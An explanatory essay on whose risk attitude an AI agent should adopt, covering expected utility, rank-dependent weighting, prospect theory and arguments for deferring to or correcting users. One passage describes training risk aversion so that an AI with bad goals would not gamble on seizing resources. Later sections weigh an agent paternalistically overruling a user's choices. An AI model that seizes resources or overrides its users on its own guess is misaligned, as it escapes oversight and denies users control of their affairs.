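# Whose risk attitude should an AI agent's objective encode?

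## What a risk attitude is and where it enters an agent's objective

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone with little supervision, for example by buying, booking, investing or driving. The results of most such actions are uncertain, so the agent must often choose between safe options and risky ones. A risk attitude is how much average payoff a chooser will give up for certainty, or for a chance of a large gain. People's risk attitudes differ considerably, and an agent has one too, even if nobody chose it.

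A traveller asks an agent to book a flight to a cousin's wedding. The agent can book a cheap itinerary with forty minutes to change planes or a direct flight that costs far more. The traveller has given the date and the city but said nothing about missed connections, and the agent still has to choose.

Consumer agents now make purchases of this sort. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened its Dots, assistants that can buy things through the accounts a user connects, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Since September, Booking.com has had an agent that books trips (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). United Airlines, however, announced in November that it was banning agents from booking its flights (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

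### Expected utility and risk neutrality

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty has two ingredients. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights, and a probability is a number for how likely it is. Expected utility multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose the traveller scores the direct flight at 70, and the cheap flight at 100 if the connection holds and 0 if it fails. The chance of making the connection is 80%, so the cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. An agent that maximises expected utility books the cheap flight, and would do so whenever the chance of making the connection is above 70%.

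Expected utility doesn't measure how spread out the outcomes are. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with three bets whose payoffs are in units of utility. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a draw from a million balls, where one ball wins 5.5 million and any other loses 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5, after rounding. Someone who is risk neutral ranks options by their average value alone and so has no reason to prefer the first bet to the second, though almost anybody else would see a difference between them.

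The usual measure of a risk attitude is the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured it in language models with a gamble that pays 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. They had each model choose between that gamble and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and looked for the amount at which it switched from the gamble to the sure payment. A risk-neutral chooser switches at 10, the average payoff. One who switches at 7 is risk averse, and one who doesn't switch until 13 is risk seeking.

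### Two sources of caution

A gamble can have a low certainty equivalent because each extra unit of most goods adds less utility than the last. A second thousand dollars usually helps a person less than the first, so utility flattens as money grows. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models to be careful with money and computing power. They use the curve u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of −(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1) = −0.684. The sure amount with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent that maximises expected utility with this curve takes the flip over a sure $37 but declines it for a sure $39, and its caution comes entirely from the curve's shape.

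Curvature that strong has odd effects at larger stakes. Because the curve levels off, this agent would take a sure $70 over a coin flip for any prize, even a billion dollars. Dhoot and colleagues want something like that in an AI system with bad goals, which might otherwise gamble on seizing resources instead of accepting a modest payment to cooperate. In a person, this preference would be bizarre, which is one reason to doubt that flattening utility explains all the caution people show over small sums.

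An agent can also be cautious about value itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree on everything that seems relevant. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. The mediocre restaurant takes reservations. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. Their ratings already account for any flattening of the utility curve, so Kate is giving up expected utility in exchange for safety.

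One can reply that Kate must value reliability, so the ratings were wrong and her choice maximises expected utility after all. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this reply, and anyone who takes "utility" to mean whatever numbers fit a person's choices can always make it. But it doesn't help her agent much, because an agent with Kate's honest restaurant ratings and an accurate estimate of the odds would still send her to queue at the wrong restaurant.

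Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish the two sources in principle, and note that economic models often combine them into a single parameter. A person who prefers a small certain sum to a slim chance of a huge one may dislike the risk or may have no use for the huge sum, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

### Rank-dependent utility

A formula can encode caution about value by changing the probability weights instead of the utilities. Probability weighting means treating a stated probability as if it were larger or smaller when choosing. The obvious method is to transform each probability separately, but this can assign a higher value to a worse gamble. Suppose a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186 and a 20% chance gets 0.261. A 20% chance of winning 100 is then worth 26. Replacing it with a 10% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 99 raises the value to 37, even though the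 new gamble is worse.

Weighting each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes, as well as by its probability, fixes this problem. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) credit the idea for gambles with known probabilities to the economist John Quiggin (1982).

1. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ.
2. For each outcome, take the probability of getting that outcome or anything better, and put it through a weighting function w. The function rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1.
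3. Do the same with the probability of getting something strictly better, and subtract. The difference is the outcome's decision weight: πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ). Nothing beats the best outcome, so its weight is just w(pₙ).
4. Multiply each utility by its decision weight and add: RDU = π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ).

The decision weights always sum to 1, and splitting a prize into two slightly worse ones no longer raises a gamble's value. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) explains that expected utility is the special case where w(p) = p, and that also setting u(x) = x gives the expected payoff.

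Tversky and Kahneman proposed this shape for w:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The function is a straight line when g = 1. When g is below 1, it is steep near both ends and shallow in the middle, so it overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. In their experiment, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure sums, and the median g for gains was 0.61.

If g is 0.61 and utility equals money, the person's risk attitude comes only from the probability weighting. A 10% chance of 1,000 has an average payoff of 100, but w(0.10) = 0.186, so its certainty equivalent is about 186. A 90% chance of 1,000 has an average payoff of 900, but w(0.90) = 0.712, so its certainty equivalent is about 712. The same person, with the same g, would pay nearly double the average payoff for the 10% chance and give up about a fifth of the average payoff to avoid a 10% risk of getting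 nothing. An agent whose risk attitude is a single setting between cautious and bold could not reproduce both choices.

A single test question would not identify them either. An agent with this weighting values a coin flip for $100 at $42, close to the $38 for the agent with the flattening curve. But the first agent values a 10% chance of $1,000 at $186, while the second values it at about $11.

The same arithmetic applies to the wedding flight. An 80% chance of making the connection gets a weight of 0.61, so the cheap flight is worth 61 against the direct flight's 70, and an agent with these weights books the direct one. It would accept the connection only if the chance of making it were above 89%, while the expected-utility agent, with the same scores for the outcomes and the same estimate of the odds, would accept anything above 70%.

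### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a problem that shows why adjusting the utilities cannot always replace adjusting the weights. It consists of two choices, first between A and B and then between C and D. The table uses utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, with g at 0.61 again.

| Option | What it pays | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
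|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 10% chance of $5m, 89% chance of $1m, 1% chance of nothing | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| C | 11% chance of $1m, 89% chance of nothing | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| D | 10% chance of $5m, 90% chance of nothing | 0.12 | 0.22 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities takes the $5 million gamble both times, choosing B over A and D over C. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people prefer A in the first choice and D in the second. No other set of utilities for the three amounts would lead an expected-utility maximiser to share those preferences. Going from A to B swaps an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Going from C to D makes the same swap, so an expected-utility maximiser who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C.

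Rank-dependent utility gives the common answer. In option B, the $5 million has a weight of w(0.10) = 0.186, and the $1 million has a weight of w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.912 − 0.186 = 0.726. The total is 0.726 × 1 + 0.186 × 1.2, about 0.95, which is less than the sure million's value of 1. In the second pair, D has the higher value, at 0.186 × 1.2 = 0.22 against w(0.11) × 1 = 0.20. The weight of one percentage point of probability differs between the pairs. Falling from certainty to 99% reduces the weight by 0.088, while falling from 11% to 10% reduces it by 0.009, about a tenth as much.

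Professionals make these choices too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a version in which the payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day's close. In the first problem, the managers could choose a certain $25,000 or a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. An expected-utility maximiser should choose the same way in both problems, since both options lose the same amount in the same case. But 68% of the managers chose the safe option in the first problem, 77% chose the bet in the second, and 53% did both. A defender of expected utility can still argue that getting nothing after turning down a sure payment is a worse outcome than getting nothing when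 no sure payment was offered. The agent then needs utilities for how each outcome came about, as well as for the money.

### What cumulative prospect theory adds

Cumulative prospect theory, the model in Tversky and Kahneman's paper, applies rank-dependent weighting separately to gains and losses. A person using it evaluates changes from a reference point, which is where they see themselves as standing, rather than final wealth. Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less the further the outcome is from that point. In the median estimate, losses count for a little over twice as much as gains of the same size. To accept a coin flip that could lose them $50, the students in the study wanted a chance to win about $101.

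Moving the reference point changes people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, increased the loss to $50, and asked how large the prize would have to be to make up for it. The median answer was $112, so people wanted $62 more in winnings to offset a $30 larger loss. They then added $70 to every figure in the starting bet and to the worsened outcome, which turned all of them into gains. People then wanted only $29 more to offset the same $30 reduction. Rank-dependent utility without a reference point cannot account for a difference that large.

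An agent that copies this pattern needs a reference point that separates gains from losses, which an agent using rank-dependent utility alone does not. If the traveller misses the connection and pays $300 for a new ticket, the agent could count that as a loss or as a smaller saving on a trip that was cheap to begin with. Which flight it books depends on this setting, and the traveller has probably never thought about it.

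### Where an attitude enters an agent

An agent can have a risk attitude even if nobody specifies a weighting function. The most direct source is the objective function, the score that designers build a system to maximise. In the standard approach, they assign a score to each outcome, then program or train the system to get the highest expected score. Taking the expectation fixes the risk attitude because it is the same as setting w(p) = p, so each outcome counts in proportion to its probability and the spread of scores doesn't matter. If the score is dollars saved, the agent is risk neutral about dollars. If each extra dollar adds less to the score than the last, the agent is cautious about dollars but still risk neutral about the score. Designers can choose scores that imitate much of human caution, but no score that depends only on dollars can reproduce the Allais choices.

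There are serious arguments for maximising expectations, which Clatterbuck and colleagues sort into arguments from axioms of rational choice and arguments from the long-run benefits of following the rule. These are reasons to choose risk neutrality, and a designer who maximises expectations out of habit has still chosen it.

Training data and human feedback can also shape an agent's risk attitude, and for agents built on language models they are probably a more important influence. A system that learns by imitation picks up the caution or daring in the choices it copies. If it learns from people's comparisons between answers, it picks up what the raters reward, so raters who mark down a good bet because it happened to lose will teach it to be too cautious. Developers can also instil a risk attitude deliberately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open-source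 model towards two known levels of risk aversion, then recovered both levels from its choices on menus it had not seen in training.

A system prompt, the text that a developer or business places before each conversation, can give an agent a risk attitude without any training. A travel company could write "prefer refundable fares" there and make every customer's agent more cautious. Dhoot and colleagues tried the same written character both as a system prompt and as a training target. It included the line "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They judged that words like these could mean almost anything, so every version also stated the utility curve and its coefficient. A system prompt has no effect once someone removes it, which was part of their reason for training the character in.

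The user's own instruction can convey a risk attitude, as "Don't let me miss this wedding" and "cheapest you can find" both do. Users can also convey one by making sample choices for the agent to learn from, an approach that *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares with written prompts. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval. A final approval gives the user less control than it seems to, because an agent that proposes one fare has already used a risk attitude to rank it against the others.

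These sources can conflict, as when a cautious model has a system prompt telling it to hunt for bargains and the user has asked only for "something sensible". There are four main answers to whose attitude the agent should then follow. Under deference, the agent follows the user's risk attitude, even when that means taking long shots. Under correction, it follows the user's attitude after someone has removed what they judge to be error. The third answer lets developers or regulators decide, and they might set one attitude for everybody or only limit the range. The fourth uses the attitude of the affected public, meaning the people other than the user who bear the consequences of the agent's risky choices.

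## The case for copying the user's own attitude

Someone who acts in another person's name usually tries to act as that person would. An assistant whose boss hates tight schedules leaves an hour between meetings, even if the assistant would be fine with ten minutes. Clatterbuck and colleagues base their proxy model of AI agents on such relationships. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should take risks as the user would, and its developers should fit it closely to that individual.

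The main reason for an agent to copy the user's risk attitude is to represent the user faithfully. People treat what an attorney or a personal assistant does as the client's own conduct. If an AI agent answering a user's email turns down a decent offer in the hope of a better one, the person at the other end will conclude that the user likes to gamble. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that users can share responsibility for what a well-matched agent does, since in a sense the user and the agent acted together. If the agent is far bolder or more timid than they are, users may reasonably disown its actions. A matched agent is also easier to predict, because users can ask themselves what they would do.

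This argument doesn't cover every agent. An airline doesn't judge a passenger's character by a forty-minute connection, so faithfulness matters little for the wedding flight. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it is unclear which risk attitude suits an agent that is only a tool for getting results. Deferring to the user's attitude on purchases and bookings therefore needs a different justification.

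### Three views of choosing for someone else

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, considers a patient with two possible treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The patient values every year equally. With Treatment 2 the patient loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it, but Thoma thinks a patient could rationally choose either.

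Now somebody else has to choose for the patient, and knows what the patient values and how the patient feels about risk. On what Thoma calls the permissive view, this person may apply any rational risk attitude, including their own. On the required view, they must apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever they or the patient would prefer. On the deferential view, they should apply the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it after a reasonable effort to find out.

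Neither intuition nor ordinary practice settles whether we should defer to other people's risk attitudes when we choose for them. Thoma cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks we believe we must defer when we know the other person's attitude, and Luc Bovens, who finds it reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. In a meta-analysis that Thoma also cites, people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to the choices they made for them.

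Bovens's reason is that people who decide for others feel responsible when things go badly, and may refuse to let a disaster happen while they are in charge. That makes more sense for a surgeon than for an AI booking agent. If anyone is responsible for the agent's choice, it is the developer, and a developer's wish to avoid blame seems a poor reason to make a traveller who is willing to risk a connection pay for the direct flight.

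### Is a risk attitude a means or part of what people value?

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a fairly cautious client whose financial adviser has put the client's retirement savings into an extremely risky bet. The bet could have wiped out the savings, but it paid off, and the client now has slightly more than they would have had with a safer investment. Has the client lost anything of value?

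Suppose an AI agent bets a client's savings and wins. If a risk attitude is only a means of getting what one wants, the bet doesn't seem to have been bad for the client, who wanted money and got it. But if the client also cares about not having the savings put at risk, the bet was bad for the client even though it won.

The example is a little unfair to the means view. A bet that could wipe out a pension is reckless by almost anyone's standards, so some of the outrage probably has nothing to do with the mismatch. In Thoma's cleaner version, someone picks Treatment 2 for a patient who would have picked Treatment 1, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. Both treatments were reasonable, and it is much less obvious that the patient has a complaint.

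We can't tell from behaviour alone which view is right. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. They might just have different strategies, or Pat might find a rushed trip unpleasant even when she makes the flight. Thoma thinks real people may have both kinds of attitude, which would make the two hard to separate in practice.

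If people value safety or a chance of a large gain for its own sake, anyone who should respect their values should respect their risk attitudes too. But if a risk attitude is only a means to the user's ends, an agent with a different but reasonable attitude is still pursuing those ends. Thoma gives the analogy of a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. A friend who shops for them and takes the one on the right hasn't disrespected them.

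Risk attitudes may matter more than that. Thoma suggests they could be character traits central to a person's identity, or settled resolutions about how to weigh good and bad prospects, though she doubts that such resolutions bind a delegate. The means view also supports a more modest argument for deference. If no reasonable attitude serves the user's ends better than another, copying the user's own serves those ends no worse and makes the agent easier to predict.

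### Why caution need not be an error

Copying a user's risk attitude would be a bad idea if the attitude were a mistake, but Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that caution about value need not be a mistake. When one action guarantees something fairly good and another offers a chance of something much better, she thinks a person's utilities and probabilities don't settle the choice. The person must also decide how much a guarantee is worth compared with a chance. Expected utility theory gives everyone the same answer to that question, but Buchak thinks rational people can differ on it, just as they can want different things.

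Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has the same arithmetic as rank-dependent utility, with a risk function r in place of w. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, where p is the probability of the better one, the value is:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The person starts with the worst they could get and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and a coin flip for $100 is worth only $25 to them if they value each dollar equally. A patient with the same function values Treatment 2 at −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42 years. That is worse than a certain loss of two years, so this patient takes Treatment 1.

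Buchak's theory differs from others in what its weights mean. The patient who gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.81 still believes that the chance is 90%, and better information about the odds would change nothing. Buchak says that r measures how a person pursues several aims when they can't be sure of achieving them all, and that it is neither a belief nor a desire. An agent that copies r therefore doesn't copy a false belief about the odds.

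Leaving r out and putting all of the caution into the utilities would bring back the bizarre choices at larger stakes. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that even mild caution is enough to cause them. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 at any level of wealth. If flattening utility alone explains this, they must also turn down a coin flip that could lose $1,000, no matter how much it could win.

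Buchak's argument works best for people who worry about the worst case. But the typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment also overweighted small chances of winning. Concern for the worst case can't explain this, although her formula allows it, since r only has to run from 0 to 1 without ever falling. A defender would have to add that some people reasonably care about the best case as well. Some critics think any such weighting is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the most widely discussed worry is that it makes people's choices inconsistent over time.

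Even if Buchak's defence of cautious risk attitudes is right, it doesn't show that an agent should copy a cautious user. She treats risk attitudes as means, so she can show that the user's caution isn't a mistake without showing that an equally cautious agent would serve the user's ends any better. The reason to copy the user would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from respect for the user's right to decide.

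### Paternalism and neutrality

Doctors already defer to patients about how good or bad different outcomes would be. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the usual reasons for this, autonomy and wellbeing, apply to risk as well. A doctor who has to decide for a patient can respect the patient's autonomy by trying to make the decision the patient would have made, which requires considering the patient's risk attitude. As for wellbeing, some philosophers think it consists in getting what one prefers, and others think preferences are good evidence of it. Patients have preferences about the risks they run, and Makins sees no reason to treat these differently from their other preferences.

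The argument from autonomy carries over well to AI agents. Thoma finds it most plausible when the delegate makes a choice that the other person would ordinarily have made themselves. Most consumer agents make choices of this kind, such as picking the flight that the traveller would otherwise have picked themselves. If the agent overrides the traveller's attitude to risk for the traveller's own good, without asking, then the agent, or at least its developer, is being paternalistic.

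Thoma also discusses liberal neutrality, the idea that a state shouldn't favour one conception of the good life over another. A state can stay neutral by deferring to citizens' own values, and she raises the possibility that policymakers also shouldn't impose one way of pursuing those values. The same reasoning supports letting users set their agent's attitude to risk. If reasonable people disagree about how much a guarantee is worth, a developer that gives every agent the same attitude imposes one view on all its users.

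Neutrality is probably less binding on a company than on a state, because users who dislike one agent can often switch to another. A setting also does little for users who never open it, since they get whatever default the developer chose.

An agent needs a default because it doesn't know a new user's risk attitude. Thoma reports Buchak's proposal that someone choosing for a person whose attitude they don't know should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak reasons that a delegate could reasonably be faulted for being too bold, but not for being too careful within those limits. Thoma points out that this asymmetry needs a justification. It looks doubtful for the wedding flight, where a traveller short of money could complain about an agent that bought the expensive ticket. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for one person is closely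 connected to dividing benefits and burdens among several, and used this connection to derive a framework for both known and unknown attitudes.

### Investment advice as a precedent

Financial regulators have for years required something like deference to a client's attitude to risk. The EU's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II) requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to find out a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and to make recommendations that fit both. A supplementing regulation holds the firm responsible for this assessment even when an automated system carries it out. A firm that hasn't obtained the information may not make a recommendation.

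The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given an investment profile that includes risk tolerance. Automated advisers generally register as investment advisers and so owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. In 2017 the Commission's staff suggested that these firms design their questionnaires to catch inconsistent answers.

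So the law already expects some software to find out how its users feel about risk and act accordingly. This precedent supports copying the client's attitude, but within limits. A client who is eager to gamble but can't afford to lose fails the European test. Clatterbuck and colleagues also note that advisers tend to offer packages put together by experts instead of giving clients full control over each investment.

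### Reckless users

Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 mph over the speed limit and cut across lanes. A self-driving car shouldn't copy this driver. Supporters of deference can easily agree, because the argument from autonomy is about people's control over their own affairs, and the driver is risking other people's lives.

Users who endanger only themselves are a harder case. A human adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, as Clatterbuck and colleagues observe, but doesn't have to help. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes* (2023), a reply to Makins, objects that his account neglects whether the patient's attitude is reasonable. Makins does acknowledge that letting people make unwise choices differs from making unwise choices for them, and he doesn't claim to have shown that doctors must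 do the latter.

One solution, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call deference with guardrails, is for the agent to copy the user's attitude unless it falls outside a reasonable range. This keeps most of the appeal of deference if the range is wide, but a narrow range would leave the agent little to copy. Someone other than the user has to set the range, and Clatterbuck and colleagues regard the limits of reasonableness as an open question.

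### Users whose attitudes conflict

A client may always prefer certificates of deposit to stocks and also be very anxious about retiring with too little money. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an adviser can't defer to both attitudes, since always choosing the safe investment will very probably leave the client with less money.

Even a single, stable risk function can lead to this kind of conflict. A client with r(p) = p² who values each dollar equally would decline a coin flip that wins $250 or loses $100, because it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 350 = −$12.50 to them. Ten such flips as a package are worth about $442 to the same client, because the chance of losing money overall is only about 5%. An agent that considered the flips separately would decline all ten, even though the client would have been happy to pay for the package.

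Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a related problem for Buchak's theory, which is meant to explain cautious choices like the common ones in Allais's problem. They show that when the gambles include everything else at stake in a person's life, the model can come out risk seeking under one natural way of describing them. To copy someone's attitude, an agent therefore has to know how much of their life to consider at once, and the risk function r doesn't contain that information. The agent can defer to the user on this if the user says how much to consider, but a record of separate choices won't reveal it.

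### Users who want an agent to do better

Many people use an agent because they hope it will choose better than they do. It can often do this while still copying their attitude to risk. For example, if a traveller thinks they have a 95% chance of making a connection when the true chance is 80%, they benefit from an agent that combines the true figure with their own attitude to risk.

Other users don't want their attitude copied. Thoma suggests that a cautious person might like a delegate to be more daring. Makins describes one patient who always plays it safe but wishes they didn't, and another who habitually takes risks but doesn't endorse doing so. He proposes deferring to the risk attitude that people want to have on reflection, whatever they usually do. He thinks this also helps if risk attitudes are only means to people's ends, since people can have desires about how they pursue those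 ends.

If a user tells the agent to be bolder than they are, it can follow the instruction. When the user has said nothing, the right choice is much less clear. An agent might look at years of cautious choices and conclude that its user would, on reflection, prefer to take more risks. If it acted on that conclusion, it would be overruling those choices based on a guess, and it would need some way to tell which of them were mistakes.

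## The case for correcting the user's attitude first

One way to find mistakes in a user's choices is to pick a theory of good choice in advance and count every departure from it as an error. Decision analysts have done this for more than thirty years, usually using expected utility. An agent that did the same would keep the user's values for outcomes and replace her probability weights with the real probabilities.

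The best-known proposal of this kind is Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (2001). It is meant for professionals who decide for a client, such as a doctor whose unconscious patient once answered a survey about health risks. It uses prospect theory to interpret the patient's answers and expected utility to work out what the doctor should do.

### From an answer to a corrected choice

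Suppose a user is asked what chance of winning $1,000 would be exactly as good to her as $500 for sure, and she says 70%. An analyst who sets u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, and assumes that she maximises expected utility, will conclude that u(500) = 0.70 × 1 = 0.70.

But suppose she weights probabilities like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, with g at 0.61. Then w(0.70) is about 0.53, so her answer means u(500) is about 0.53. She asked for a high chance mostly because she treats a 70% chance as if it were about 53%. Only a small part of her caution comes from valuing the second $500 less than the first.

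The agent now uses 0.53 as the utility of $500 and calculates expected utility with the real probabilities. If someone offers her either $500 or a 60% chance of $1,000, the agent takes the gamble because its expected utility is 0.60. She would have refused it, because w(0.60) is about 0.47, which is less than 0.53. The agent accepts every gamble for $1,000 with a chance between 53% and 70%, all of which she would refuse.

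Doctors have met the same problem with the standard gamble, in which patients say what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with an illness. *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices* (1995) argued that a general dislike of gambling distorts the answers. Patients then seem more risk averse than they are, and their answers overstate how good they find life with the illness. Recording a user's value as 0.70 when it is 0.53 is the same mistake.

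The wording of the question can distort the answer too. Someone who hears "$500 for sure" may treat the $500 as already hers and see winning nothing as a loss. A person who values every dollar equally has a true u(500) of 0.50. If she also had the median probability weights and loss aversion from Tversky and Kahneman's study, she would need a 65% chance of $1,000 to give up the sure $500 if she saw both prizes as gains, and a 79% chance if she saw the $500 as already hers.

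Analysts can also fix the gamble and ask for the sure sum that matches it. If people maximised expected utility, both methods would give the same utilities, but in practice they don't. Bleichrodt and colleagues found in an experiment that their correction removed the difference. This suggests that the corrected utilities measure something more stable than the raw ones, though it doesn't show that people would want anyone to act on them.

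### The sure-thing principle

Correcting people towards expected utility makes sense only if they ought to maximise it. One argument that they should uses the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result whenever some event happens, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage, who built his 1954 theory of expected utility on axioms of this kind, found that his own first answers to Allais's problem broke the rule. His version had prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He rewrote the four options as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

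| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2.5m | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2.5m | nothing |

Savage at first preferred option 1 to option 2, and option 4 to option 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in options 1 and 2, and the same in options 3 and 4, so he ignored them. Both problems then came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he switched from option 4 to option 3 and believed he had corrected an error.

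Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see nothing wrong with what Savage did but doubt that it was the only right response. Savage imagined a third situation, in which he was certain to hold one of the first eleven tickets, and let his preference there overrule one of his two original preferences. Someone who felt surer about option 4 could have given up option 1 instead. Anyone who accepts Buchak's defence of caution could keep both preferences, because tickets 12 to 100 are what make option 1 a guarantee.

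### Plans that change midway

Another argument is that people who weight probabilities make plans they don't keep, and that others can profit from this. Suppose the user from the first example holds a ticket that pays $500 if a draw comes up, which happens one time in four. A trader offers to replace it, for $5, with one that gives her a 60% chance of $1,000 if the same draw comes up.

1. Before the draw, her own ticket is a 25% chance of $500, with a value to her of w(0.25) × 0.53 = 0.16. The trader's ticket is a 15% chance of $1,000, with a value of w(0.15) = 0.23. She pays the $5 and exchanges them.
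2. If the draw doesn't come up, she gets nothing and is $5 poorer.
3. If the draw does come up, she has a 60% chance of $1,000, which has a value of 0.47. The trader offers her $500 for it, less another $5. A sure $500 has a value of 0.53, so she accepts.

She finishes with $490 instead of $500, or loses $5 instead of breaking even. An expected-utility maximiser can't fall into this trap, because waiting for the draw divides the value of both tickets by four and doesn't change which is better.

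The user can avoid this, however, without maximising expected utility. She can resolve before the draw to keep the 60% chance, and then she pays $5 once and gets the gamble she wanted. If she doubts that she'll stick to this, she can refuse the first exchange because she foresees that she would sell the ticket back.

An AI agent may be able to stick to a plan more easily than a person, since its developer can program it to. But after the draw, the user would rather have the $500. An agent that keeps the gamble follows her earlier preference instead of her current one, and it isn't obvious that copying her risk attitude requires this.

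The argument is also limited because people can be safe from traders without having the consistent preferences that expected utility requires. Infante and colleagues point out that a person who refuses every exchange can't lose money in this way. Yet no ranking of the options explains her choices unless the ranking depends on what she already has.

### More than one consistent agent

Suppose the arguments succeed anyway, and the agent should maximise expected utility. It still has no reason to set the utility of $500 at 0.53. An agent that took her answer at face value and used 0.70 would be just as consistent, and the trader couldn't exploit it. The two agents disagree about both of the choices she faced:

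| Who chooses | $500 for sure, or a 60% chance of $1,000 | 25% chance of $500, or 15% chance of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | $500 (0.53 against 0.47) | 15% chance of $1,000 (0.23 against 0.16) |
| Face-value agent, u(500) = 0.70 | $500 (0.70 against 0.60) | 25% chance of $500 (0.175 against 0.15) |
| Corrected agent, u(500) = 0.53 | 60% chance of $1,000 (0.60 against 0.53) | 15% chance of $1,000 (0.15 against 0.13) |

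Each agent overrules her once. Anyone who prefers the corrected agent has to believe that 0.53 is how much she values the $500, and that she should pursue what she values without any further caution.

Thoma examines this belief in *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023), a paper on the correction procedure. She thinks the best defence of correction is that it leaves people's ends alone and only improves the means they choose. We generally object less to this than to someone imposing ends on us. But the defence works only if the agent knows the user's ends and has a better way of pursuing them than the user does.

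The evidence for the first condition is thin. Thoma cites some studies in which utilities estimated with prospect theory matched people's direct judgements of how much they preferred one outcome to another, but one of these studies used only gambles with two possible gains. Choices alone also can't show whether people care about the gamble itself, as with Pat's early arrival at the airport. Bleichrodt and colleagues partly allow for such concerns. If a person has real reasons to mind losses more than she welcomes equal gains, they include this in her utility, and they correct only the loss aversion that depends on how someone words the question.

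Thoma's objection on the second condition is harder to answer. She imagines that Cookie Monster values every cookie equally but would take 47 cookies over a coin flip for 100 or none. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally but prefers the flip. Thoma thinks both choices are reasonable. Both characters can also satisfy the axioms of expected utility, because the utilities that fit a person's choices can reflect caution as well as value. Someone who chose the coin flip for Cookie Monster would respect his ends but wouldn't pursue them any better than he does.

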